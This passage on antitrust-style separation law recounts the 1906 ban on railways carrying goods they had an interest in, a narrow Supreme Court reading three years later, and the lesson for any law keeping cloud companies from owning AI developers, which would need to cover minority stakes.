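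Congress could order any of these separations without a finding that anyone had broken the law. It did so in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced or had an interest in. Three years later the Supreme Court read the law narrowly and let a railway carry coal from a mining company in which it merely owned stock. A law that kept cloud companies from owning AI developers could fail in the same way if it did not cover minority stakes.
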